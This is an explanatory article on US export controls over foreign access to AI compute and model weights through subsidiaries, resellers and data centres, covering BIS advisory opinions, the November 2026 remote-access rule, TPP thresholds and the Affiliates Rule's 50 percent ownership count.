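# Controls on foreign access to AI compute and model weights through intermediaries

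## How computing power and model weights pass between companies

Controls on foreign access to AI compute and model weights are government rules that limit which foreign companies may use a country's most advanced AI technology. AI compute is the processing power of advanced AI chips, whether owned or rented. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. The United States began restricting sales of the chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened the rules. It again explained that models trained on such chips can help in the design of weapons and surveillance systems (BIS, 2023).

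Rules of this kind are simplest to apply when servers are shipped directly to a buyer in China. But a Chinese company can get the same computing power through an intermediary, a company between the supplier and the eventual user, such as a subsidiary, a reseller or a data centre operator. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes how companies headquartered in China have used advanced chips remotely by renting capacity in data centres outside China, a practice that a US rule has restricted since 19 November 2026.

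The US Bureau of Industry and Security now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence". A footnote in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the change to Executive Order 14434. In recent US documents, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the phrase doesn't imply a system more capable than people.

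### Five things that can change hands

In an invented example, Developer X, a company in Shanghai, wants to train a large model but cannot lawfully buy the chips it needs. X has a wholly owned subsidiary, S, in Singapore. R, a reseller also in Singapore, buys and resells servers and sells some computing time. M operates a data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor for training and running AI models. The chips are in 250 servers of eight each. R and M have local owners, and X owns no part of either.

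X could buy shares in M. If it bought 60 percent, M would still own all its servers and none of them would move, but X could choose M's directors and, through them, decide who uses the servers.

Or X could buy assets instead of shares. These could be the 250 servers, the building with its power supply, or a copy of a model's weights. Unlike with a server, the seller still has the weights after selling a copy, and the buyer can make more copies at almost no cost.

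Shipments and sales often happen together, but either can happen without the other. If M sent fifty of its servers to its own branch in Indonesia, controlled goods would cross a border without changing owner. S could also buy servers in M's hall and leave them there, in which case they would change owner without moving.

Renting is a service. S signs a contract for M's chips by the month, and X's engineers log in from Shanghai, upload data and code, run the training and download the result. X never owns or handles a chip. If M closes the account, X loses the computing power at once but keeps what it has already produced, most importantly the weights of the model it trained.

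X could also use a hosted model, which another company has trained and runs on its own servers. X sends in questions or documents and receives answers, but it holds no weights and cannot choose which chips run the model. On rented chips X can run any program, including one that trains a new model, whereas a hosted model gives it only the functions the host offers.

### Two kinds of government review

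Investment screening is government review of foreign purchases of companies or assets on national security grounds. Officials start by asking who is buying the business and who is behind the buyer, then ask what the business has that might be sensitive. If X bid for 60 percent of M, a Malaysian company, the decision would lie first with the Malaysian government.

Export control officials start with the item, asking what it is, where it is going, who will have it there and for what purpose. X's bid for M would also interest them, but for a different reason. If X became M's parent, the next shipment of chips to M would go to a Chinese-owned company.

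Screening and export control also differ in how long they last. A screening case opens with a particular purchase and ends with a decision, sometimes with conditions attached. Export control still applies to goods after they are sold. The US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, extends them to all items of US origin "wherever located". A server that R bought lawfully three years ago is still subject to the rules when R sells it today.

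The same chapter also covers some goods made abroad, including products that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts and certain products made using specified US technology or software. This matters because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's leading chips. A chip can go from Taiwan to Singapore to Malaysia without entering the United States and remain subject to US law throughout. A company dealing in an item subject to the EAR has to check whether it needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

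### Export, reexport, transfer

The EAR distinguish exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move. If M sold its servers to a neighbouring company that left them in the same racks, M would have made a transfer.

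These definitions include "transmission" because software and technology can leave a country electronically. The regulations expressly count downloading some encryption software to a place outside the United States as an export. Sending a file abroad can therefore be an export, provided that the file is a controlled item. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, created a control on the weights of some advanced models. The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

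The controls use a list of country groups to test destination and ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts countries into lettered groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. The group has 22 members by the National Law Review's (2026) count, including China, Russia and Iran. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and its list prevails where the BIS table differs. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately, hence the recurring phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

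A restricted company here is one that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. X is therefore restricted. S is a Singapore company, but it is also restricted because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. R and M are not restricted. BIS added the ultimate-parent test to its chip controls in October 2023, so a server sold to S in Singapore is treated much like one sold to X.

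Much also depends on what a seller knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so R cannot protect itself just by not asking. If R has strong grounds to think that the servers it is selling will end up with a restricted company, it legally has knowledge of this even if nobody has told it.

### Along the chain from chipmaker to X

Title, possession and benefit usually pass together, but they separate on the way from the factory to Shanghai. Title is legal ownership, possession is physical control of the machine, and benefit here means use of the computing power. Suppose the chipmaker sells its chips already built into servers and ships them from a warehouse in California.

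| Step | Title to the servers | Possession | Use of the computing power | Name under the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker sells 250 servers to R and ships them to Singapore | R | R | Nobody yet | Export |
| R sells the servers to M and ships them to Malaysia | M | M | M | Reexport |
| M rents all 2,000 chips to S for a year | M | M | S, on paper | No shipment; arguably a transfer (in-country) |
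| S gives X's engineers in Shanghai the log-in details | M | M | X | No shipment; arguably a transfer (in-country) |

R acts as an ordinary trader. It owns the servers for a few weeks, stores them in a warehouse, earns a margin and never switches them on. Title and possession then pass to M and stay there. Everything a customs officer could inspect has happened by the end of the second row, and the officer would have seen a Malaysian company take delivery of servers for its own data centre, with accurate paperwork.

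M owns and holds the machines, but it cannot use the chips itself for a year because it has leased them all out. S has the contract and perhaps one employee. X gets the computing power in Shanghai, although the chips are never sent there. The regulations define a transfer by a change in "end user", and lawyers disagree about whether a new tenant is a new end user of a chip that nobody has moved.

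R's sideline makes the arrangement harder to see. M could sell R a year of computing time in bulk, and R could resell it to S. M's accounts would then show one customer, a Singaporean-owned reseller in Singapore, and an honest check of its ownership by M would not reveal X. To find X, somebody would have to ask R who its customers are, and then ask who owns S.

The table does not cover the movement of the weights. When training ends, X, which made and owns the weights, downloads them from M's storage to its own machines in Shanghai. The chips are still in Malaysia, and X no longer needs all 2,000 of them, since running the model for a modest number of users takes far less hardware than training it did.

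### Classifying chips and measuring them

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Without the second number, exporters could ship a chip inside a server without the licence it would need on its own. Some products reach the same performance but already have another number on the list for another reason, so in 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other classifications to cover them. The November 2026 rule treats the chips, the computers and the ".z" items as one group, together with the associated software and technology.

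What puts a chip in 3A090 is mostly a single figure, total processing performance (TPP), which expresses how much arithmetic the chip can do in a second. The National Law Review gives the formula in words, and written out it is short:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Training and running AI models consist mostly of these steps. Each one counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. For example, a chip that does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths.

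The National Law Review lists the H100's total processing performance (TPP) as 15,832. At 16 bits, that implies a peak of 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, since 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The TPP figure is also consistent with the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year per customer without a licence. The White House described that allowance at the time as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and 26.9 million divided by 15,832 is 1,699.

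The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is far above the thresholds in 3A090. According to a law firm's summary of the 2023 changes, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, paragraph b of 3A090 extended to chips with a TPP of 2,400, or even 1,600, if they had enough performance per unit of chip area. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from 3A090 only if their TPP was below 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that.

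BIS adds up the TPP of every chip in a group and calls the sum aggregate TPP. M's 2,000 chips come to 31,664,000. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer are needed to reach the same total. At 36,000 TPP each, about 880 of Nvidia's B200 chips would match M's installation, and twelve of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each holding 72 B200s, would come within two percent of it. A rule that counted chips would go out of date with each new generation, which is a fair argument for a measure like TPP.

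TPP is still a rough measure. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, which makes it better for many AI tasks. TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't reflect how long a chip is used. M's installation has an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million whether S rents it for a weekend or for three years, but X could do more than 500 times as much computing on it over three years.

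## The case for controlling shipments but not services

The narrowest of the four views is that governments should control the movement of chips, servers, software and technical data, but let customers freely rent time on machines that stay where they are. On this view, M would need permission to send its servers to X in Shanghai, but not to let S run programs on them in Malaysia. From 2009, BIS read its regulations in much the same way, and cloud companies built their businesses on that reading.

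### The advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells a company how the EAR apply to facts the company has described. The first on this subject, BIS (2009), was a reply to a company that had asked about selling computing capacity over the internet. The company wrote that customers would store data or run "pre-determined programs", that any software they had to download was generally open source, and that the provider could not see which applications they ran.

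BIS has said that a computing service does not come under the EAR if the provider transfers no software or technology. The regulations apply to items, and a provider of computing capacity doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The website Learn Export Compliance compares the provider to a telephone company, which isn't responsible for what people say on the line. BIS added that since the service is outside the EAR, the provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

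The company also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. BIS looked for the party that gets the main benefit, which was the customer rather than the provider. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter. The download therefore had no exporter unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

Another, less often remembered question concerned computers that had left the United States under License Exception APP. The exception allowed exports without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use the computers, in person or over a network. BIS said the condition still applied after a computer became part of a cloud, unless the cloud spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a user was on. So BIS was already restricting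 remote use in 2009, but it did so through conditions on exporting the machines.

The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (11 January 2011), dealt with the provider's own staff. US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A provider asked BIS whether it needed licences for foreign network administrators who might see customers' controlled data. BIS answered that a provider who isn't an exporter can't make a deemed export. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that a provider can make a deemed export without exporting anything, simply by letting a foreign employee see controlled technology, hence the word "deemed". He seems to be right, but his objection concerns staff who can read controlled data, so it does little to weaken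 the 2009 answer about customers who use a machine.

The third opinion extended the 2009 reasoning to software. In BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), a company described an online store whose customers used an application on a server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user only sends in data and gets processed data back, though it said there might be an export of technology. Foreign government users in some countries could therefore use certain encryption software on a US server without a licence. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out, using Adobe Photoshop as an example, that the foreign user works with the program as if it were on his own computer. But he has no copy to pass on, and he loses the program when his account closes.

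Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that all three letters depend on particular facts and mostly address providers, not users, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The 2009 facts also differ from X's, because a customer who runs pre-determined programs is doing something more modest than a developer who rents 2,000 AI chips for a year to train a new model. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. It now maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

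### What stayed under control

The opinions exempted only computing capacity. A provider makes an export if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, or if it supplies unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer how to use the system, which count as technology. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) called the area a minefield for that reason. M could give S an open-source log-in program without difficulty, but if M's engineers explained controlled, unpublished methods for running the cluster, M would need to check whether this required a licence.

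BIS told the company in 2009 that a US person needs a licence for any service, even one outside the EAR, that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This requirement does not bind M, which is not a US person. BIS also reminded the company that Treasury sanctions might require a separate licence.

In 2016 BIS addressed the users of cloud services. As Latham & Watkins explain, a company may store unclassified technology or source code on foreign servers without making an export if it encrypts the data from end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key. Someone who gets the password to a controlled design can read and keep the design, whereas X's engineers,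 when S gives them the log-in details for M's servers, can use the chips but don't learn how to make one.

BIS put some pressure on rentals before November 2026. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency said in May 2025 that supplying a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, meaning a warning sign that the seller has to resolve. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. But the direct duty still fell on whoever shipped the hardware, so M could keep renting, at some risk to its future supply.

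### Arguments from security, trade and paperwork

The security case for renting is that the owner keeps the chips. M's servers stay in Malaysia, and M can shut X out within minutes. If a server were in Shanghai, M couldn't switch it off and US officials would find it much harder to inspect. Suppliers can also do some of the monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires partners that want to keep their official status to provide 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system.

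Nvidia did this while warning customers that the Remote Access Security Act, the House-passed bill that would let Commerce control remote access, could expose them to legal trouble. Its action is therefore poor evidence of how suppliers would behave without the prospect of such a law. The limit is also loose, since M could still rent 980 of its 2,000 chips to X if it applied the limit by counting chips. Even so, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some foreign cloud providers have complained that the limit will hurt their business.

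The 2009 opinion points to a worse problem. The company that wrote to BIS said that a provider cannot see what its customers run. If that is true of M, then M can count X's hours and close its account, but it can't easily tell a model for translating documents from one for designing weapons. That would make the power to cut X off much less useful, because M wouldn't know when to use it.

The trade argument is that foreign customers who use American chips keep American companies in the lead. In a January 2025 company statement quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote that America wins "by sharing our technologies with the world". He also argued that the adoption of AI built on American technology brings growth at home and abroad, according to TechNewsWorld's *Biden Bashed Over AI Diffusion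 Policy*. The Standard's *Tech industry slams Biden's new AI chip rules* reported that cloud companies and industry associations also criticized the new controls.

They were arguing against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but their reasoning also applies to a rule on rentals. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes software for those chips and pays a data centre that will buy more of them. US cloud companies also have money at stake. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle and Google, and offered this as evidence that China could still access the chips.

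Some officials share at least part of this outlook. On the day Commerce announced the November 2026 rule, President Trump said that selling China's companies the less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). In its press release, BIS (2026) promised to promote American technology around the world. It also described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government, but the phrase doesn't show whether BIS officials disliked the policy or doubted their legal authority for it.

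The strength of the trade argument depends on what Chinese companies would do without the rentals. Tom's Hardware notes that many of them still prefer Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones for performance and reliability. A chipmaker can cite that preference as a reason to keep them as customers, but it equally suggests that cutting them off would set them back. If Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap within a year or two, Nvidia would have lost the market for little gain in security. If they needed ten years, the security gain might well justify the lost sales. Finkle's statement includes no estimate of how long they would take.

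The paperwork argument has better evidence. Scott Wise, a partner at the law firm Crowell, wrote in January 2026 that cloud companies had run their compliance for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, and that the Remote Access Security Act could seriously disrupt it. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export. The House-passed version of the bill covers remote access to any item under US export jurisdiction, not just AI chips, if the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk.

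Even *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that supports the bill to control rented compute, concedes that a broad text could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services. It recommends covering rented infrastructure and managed platforms on which customers can train models, and limiting the controls to items on the Commerce Control List.

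The argument is much weaker against a narrow rule. The November 2026 rule applies only above 12 million aggregate TPP, about 758 H100s, so a start-up that rents eight chips for a week is far below the limit. A data centre still has to question customers who turn out to be harmless. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain records of a data centre's checks on who directly or indirectly owns its customers. That is a real burden for M and its suppliers, though banks and arms dealers already bear similar ones.

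### If X may buy the chips, why not rent them?

On 15 January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some AI chips to China outright. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is not. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

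An exporter could therefore apply to ship 2,000 H200s from California to X's own building in Shanghai, and might get approval. X would then have the chips for as long as they lasted. If X instead rents the same chips from M, it has them for a year, in a building someone else runs. It is hard to see why a government that might permit the sale should worry more about the rental.

Another odd result is that a Chinese company has better prospects of getting an H200 at home than in Singapore. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presume a refusal if S, X's subsidiary, wanted the same H200s in Singapore, or if M wanted to reexport them from Malaysia to X. The reason may be practical, since an independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment before it leaves, which is easier to arrange for chips that start there.

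The reply is that BIS licenses the sale of something much more limited than what M can rent out if services are not controlled.

| | Licensed sale to X in Shanghai | Rental by M to S, on the 2009 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Any chip M has |
| Volume | Total to China and Macau at most half of what US customers have received of the same product, by TPP | As much as M can supply |
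| Users | No military or weapons users; buyer screens remote users; exporter lists those from China and seven other places | M need not ask for nationality |
| Trained weights | If the buyer rents out the chips, no transfer to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | No condition |
| Who can switch the chips off | X | M |

The cap on volume may not limit shipments much. If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, exporters could send 200,000 to China, a hundred times as many chips as M has. But BIS can at least check shipments against the cap, whereas an uncontrolled rental market has no such limit. IAPS cites reports which imply that rentals could add about 60 percent to China's stock of advanced computing power.

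Performance matters more, because the January policy does not help a company buy B200s, yet under the 2009 reading M could install B200s and rent them to S the next day. For those chips, the comparison with sales favours stricter treatment of rentals. Where X could have bought the chips, the sale would have come with conditions on users and weights. Consistency would mean putting similar conditions on the rental, and those conditions would themselves be a control on services.

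The argument still holds only for chips like the H200, which the November rule counts towards its threshold along with newer ones. If officials approve H200 sales to Shanghai but refuse to let X rent H200s in Malaysia on equivalent conditions, they will have to explain why the chips are more dangerous when X doesn't own them. BIS describes the November rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments, so the agency has accepted consistency as the test.

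### What X could still do

Controls on shipments alone would stop several of X's plans. Without a licence, the chipmaker could not ship to X or S, and M could not sell S the 250 servers in its hall.

Before November 2026, an ordinary shipment to R or M, neither of which was restricted, needed no licence, so BIS had no opportunity to attach a condition about remote users like the one it had used for exports under License Exception APP. M would take delivery lawfully and rent all 2,000 chips to S. Under the 2009 reading, it would have no duty to find out who was behind S. M would not be the exporter of X's trained weights when X downloaded them, nor could X be.

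X could rent more computing time from M the next year. If M had replaced its H100s with B200s by then, X would be using chips that BIS would presumptively refuse to license for sale to Shanghai. X could also rent from a data centre in Virginia, where the chips would never cross a border, so there would be no shipment to license.

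## The case for restricting customers by who owns them

S, X's subsidiary in Singapore, could easily get round a control on shipments if sellers had to check only the name and address on an order. The chipmaker needs a licence to ship to S only because X owns it. People who hold the second of the four views think export controls in general should work this way, depending more on who owns the customer than on which legal entity places the order.

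They argue first that companies are easy to set up. X could register a new subsidiary in days, and if BIS restricted that one by name, X could register another. A subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own contracts and debts, but its parent appoints the directors and can tell them what to buy and who may use it. When BIS widened its rules in September 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said it was "closing the loopholes and ensuring that export controls work as intended" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025).

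US rules contain two ownership tests, one based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters and the other on whether BIS has put the owners on a list.

### The headquarters test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to presume that it would approve licences to ship advanced chips to destinations other than Macau and the members of Country Group D:5. The presumption does not cover buyers that are based in those places or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Two data centres on the same street could therefore get opposite answers if one is locally owned and the other has a parent in Shenzhen.

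The wording is short, contains no percentages and ignores what the buyer has done. A Shanghai supermarket chain that wants chips in Singapore to forecast its stock fails the test just as a military contractor does. BIS defends the test on the grounds that China wants the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. If any Chinese company's computing power could end up serving that aim, distinguishing supermarkets from contractors has little point. Someone who thinks officials can tell them apart will find the test much too broad.

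The test is also narrow because it covers only advanced chips and the computers that contain them, so many ordinary American goods can still go to S without a licence.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Entity List covers far more kinds of goods. To add a company, according to the rule text in the Federal Register (2025), a committee of several departments must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests or may come to do so. A majority of the committee can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one.

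Until September 2025, BIS applied the list under what it called the "legally distinct" standard. A listed company's restrictions also covered its branches in the same country, even those with a different name, but covered legally separate subsidiaries only if BIS listed them too. BIS complained that listed companies could create new firms to deceive suppliers, and that it had to keep publishing rules to add those firms.

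The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, individually or combined. BIS applied the same threshold to owners on its Military End-User List and to some people under US sanctions. The rule also covered listed companies' branch offices abroad. Previously, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, for example, was outside the restrictions unless BIS had listed it too or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the parent. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* says this change seems to appear only in a compliance table in the rule's preamble, not in the regulations themselves.

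A list-based test covers only the owners on the list. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a government panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As long as DeepSeek is off the list, the Affiliates Rule does not cover its subsidiaries, even when the rule is in force. The headquarters test would still apply to any attempt by them to buy advanced chips.

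### How BIS counts to 50 percent

Suppose M, the Malaysian data centre operator, had different owners. Company A, which is on the Entity List, owns 60 percent of HoldCo, a holding company that is not on the list. HoldCo owns 40 percent of M. Company B, also on the list, owns 15 percent, and Malaysian investors own the other 45 percent.

One way to measure the listed companies' share of M is to multiply the ownership percentages along the chain. A owns 60 percent of HoldCo, which owns 40 percent of M, so A's share of M is 24 percent. B's 15 percent brings the total to 39 percent, and by this measure M is free to buy.

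BIS counts differently. Because A owns at least half of HoldCo, HoldCo itself becomes subject to Entity List restrictions. The text then adds up the stakes of listed companies and of "unlisted entities that are subject to" those restrictions because of their ownership. HoldCo's stake counts in full, so the total is 40 plus 15, or 55 percent, and M needs the same licences as its listed owners.

An example in the Federal Register applies the same method to two listed companies, A and B, which own 35 and 15 percent of a third, M. M becomes restricted, and so does a fourth company in which M holds half the shares. If A and B face different terms, the strictest apply. BIS might require a licence for everything it regulates when the buyer is A, but only for items on the Commerce Control List when the buyer is B. A supplier to M would then have to follow A's terms, even if A held 15 percent and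 B held 35.

The method makes sense if the aim is to identify who controls M. A chooses HoldCo's directors, who cast all of HoldCo's votes in M, including those funded by HoldCo's other investors. Multiplying the stakes gives A's share of M's profits, which is a poor guide to who decides what happens to the servers. Adding B's stake is harder to justify on the same grounds, because A and B may be strangers or rivals who never vote together. BIS's concern there is that M's goods might be diverted to either of them.

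The weakness is the abrupt threshold at 50 percent. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares the method to a light switch. Once listed companies own half of a firm, all the shares that firm holds in other companies count as listed ownership, and below half none do.

| Ownership of M | Stake under the rule's count | Stake by multiplying | Is M restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of HoldCo; HoldCo owns 40% of M; B owns 15% of M | 40 + 15 = 55% | 24 + 15 = 39% | Yes |
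| The same, but A owns 49% of HoldCo | 15% | 19.6 + 15 = 34.6% | Probably not |
| A owns 50% of HoldCo; HoldCo owns 50% of M | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of HoldCo and 40% of M; HoldCo owns 60% of M | 40% | 29.4 + 40 = 69.4% | Probably not |

In the last row, M is not covered even though A has more than two thirds of the economic interest in it, while in the third row a quarter is enough for M to be covered. The "probably" is there because BIS has not explicitly said that it ignores stakes held through a company below the threshold. Davis Polk expects BIS to ignore them, since BIS said it was adopting the Treasury's rule and the Treasury ignores them.

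### The Treasury's version

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, has used a 50 percent rule for many years. OFAC counts indirect ownership through any company in which sanctioned persons together hold at least half the shares. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, the sanctions cover both. BIS chose the same threshold partly so that exporters could reuse checks they should already be making.

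Treasury sanctions freeze property and bar Americans from dealing with the sanctioned person. BIS's restrictions apply to goods, so they also bind a foreign seller like R, which has American servers in its warehouse but may have no American staff or bank account.

According to Davis Polk, BIS also adds together the stakes of owners on its different lists, whereas the Treasury does not combine the stakes of people under different types of sanction. BIS would therefore restrict a company owned 30 percent by an Entity List firm and 20 percent by a Military End-User List firm. But the rule does not cover US companies. It would not restrict a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary in Delaware, though the subsidiary would still have to follow the export rules to send anything abroad.

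### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It is set to return automatically on 10 November 2026. BIS wrote that it would keep evaluating the security questions that unlisted affiliates raise during the suspension.

The timing was due to a trade truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes an exchange in which Washington suspended the rule and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce, known as the Busan Agreement, to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

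The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed on 9 November, a day before the rule was due to return, with its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). This moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule or considering the public comments on it. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), dated 23 November, still gives that date. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the suspension ends, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out. The Treasury's own rule and the headquarters test, which was never part of the Affiliates Rule, have applied throughout.

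The suspension is awkward for people who defend the rule as a security necessity. The government adopted the rule to close a significant loophole, then reopened the loophole within weeks in return for minerals. Officials may have thought the loophole was small, but they may equally have valued the minerals highly. Beijing's willingness to bargain over the rule suggests that the rule would have hurt Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* predicts that the rule's return will depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. During the suspension, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary is again outside the Entity List unless BIS names it.

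### Getting round an ownership test

A listed company can get around a 50 percent threshold by buying a slightly smaller stake. Suppose BIS had listed X. X could buy 49 percent of M, along with the right to choose M's chief executive, and lend M more money than it could repay at short notice. X would then largely control M without owning half of it. ArentFox Schiff reports that, according to BIS, control without 50 percent ownership does not bring a company under the rule.

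BIS did tell sellers to treat a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for further checks, and the committee can still list M by name. BIS also asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. A 25 percent threshold would cover X's 49 percent stake, but X could then hold 24 percent instead and keep the loan and the chief executive.

A test of control would avoid the problem of picking an ownership threshold, but sellers would have to apply it. A chip distributor can often find out who holds M's shares, but it is much less likely to see a private agreement about who appoints the chief executive. The main tradeoff seems to me to be that an ownership test is easier to check but also easier to evade.

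X could also take S outside the Affiliates Rule by selling 51 percent of it to its own managers, and go on doing business with it as before. The rule has no waiting period, so it stops covering a company as soon as the listed owners' share drops below half. If S's new owners run it from Singapore and X is no longer its parent, the headquarters test may stop applying as well. The EAR's catch-all General Prohibition 10 would still bar dealing in an item when a person knows, or has reason to know, that a violation has occurred or is about to. BIS's guidance, as ArentFox Schiff summarises it, is that this covers a company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one, whatever the percentages. But enforcing this requires showing what the seller knew, which the 50 percent test was meant to make unnecessary.

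Nominees, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf, are harder to deal with because the real owner doesn't appear in the records. Kharon, which sells ownership data and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reviewed the corporate records of one individual on the Entity List and found that he had transferred several companies to associates and relatives before and after his listing, one of them shortly after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. The records don't show whether he still controls the companies, and some of the sales may have been genuine.

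Moving headquarters affects the two tests differently. A company on the list stays on it after moving from Shanghai to Singapore, and it still owns its subsidiaries. The headquarters test depends on where the top company is based. Registering a parent in the Cayman Islands should not be enough to change the result, since a company can be registered in one place and headquartered in another. But if X moved its executives and board to Singapore and left most of its engineers in Shanghai, it would have a serious argument that it was no longer a restricted company, even if mostly the same people were using the chips.

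The headquarters test is also hard to apply when ownership is shared. In the HoldCo example, no single company owns most of M, so it is unclear whether M has an ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule gives a clear answer in that case if A and B are on the list.

### Who has to resolve the doubt

All of this assumes that a seller can find out who a customer's shareholders are. In some countries it can't, as BIS acknowledged when it described opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate data.

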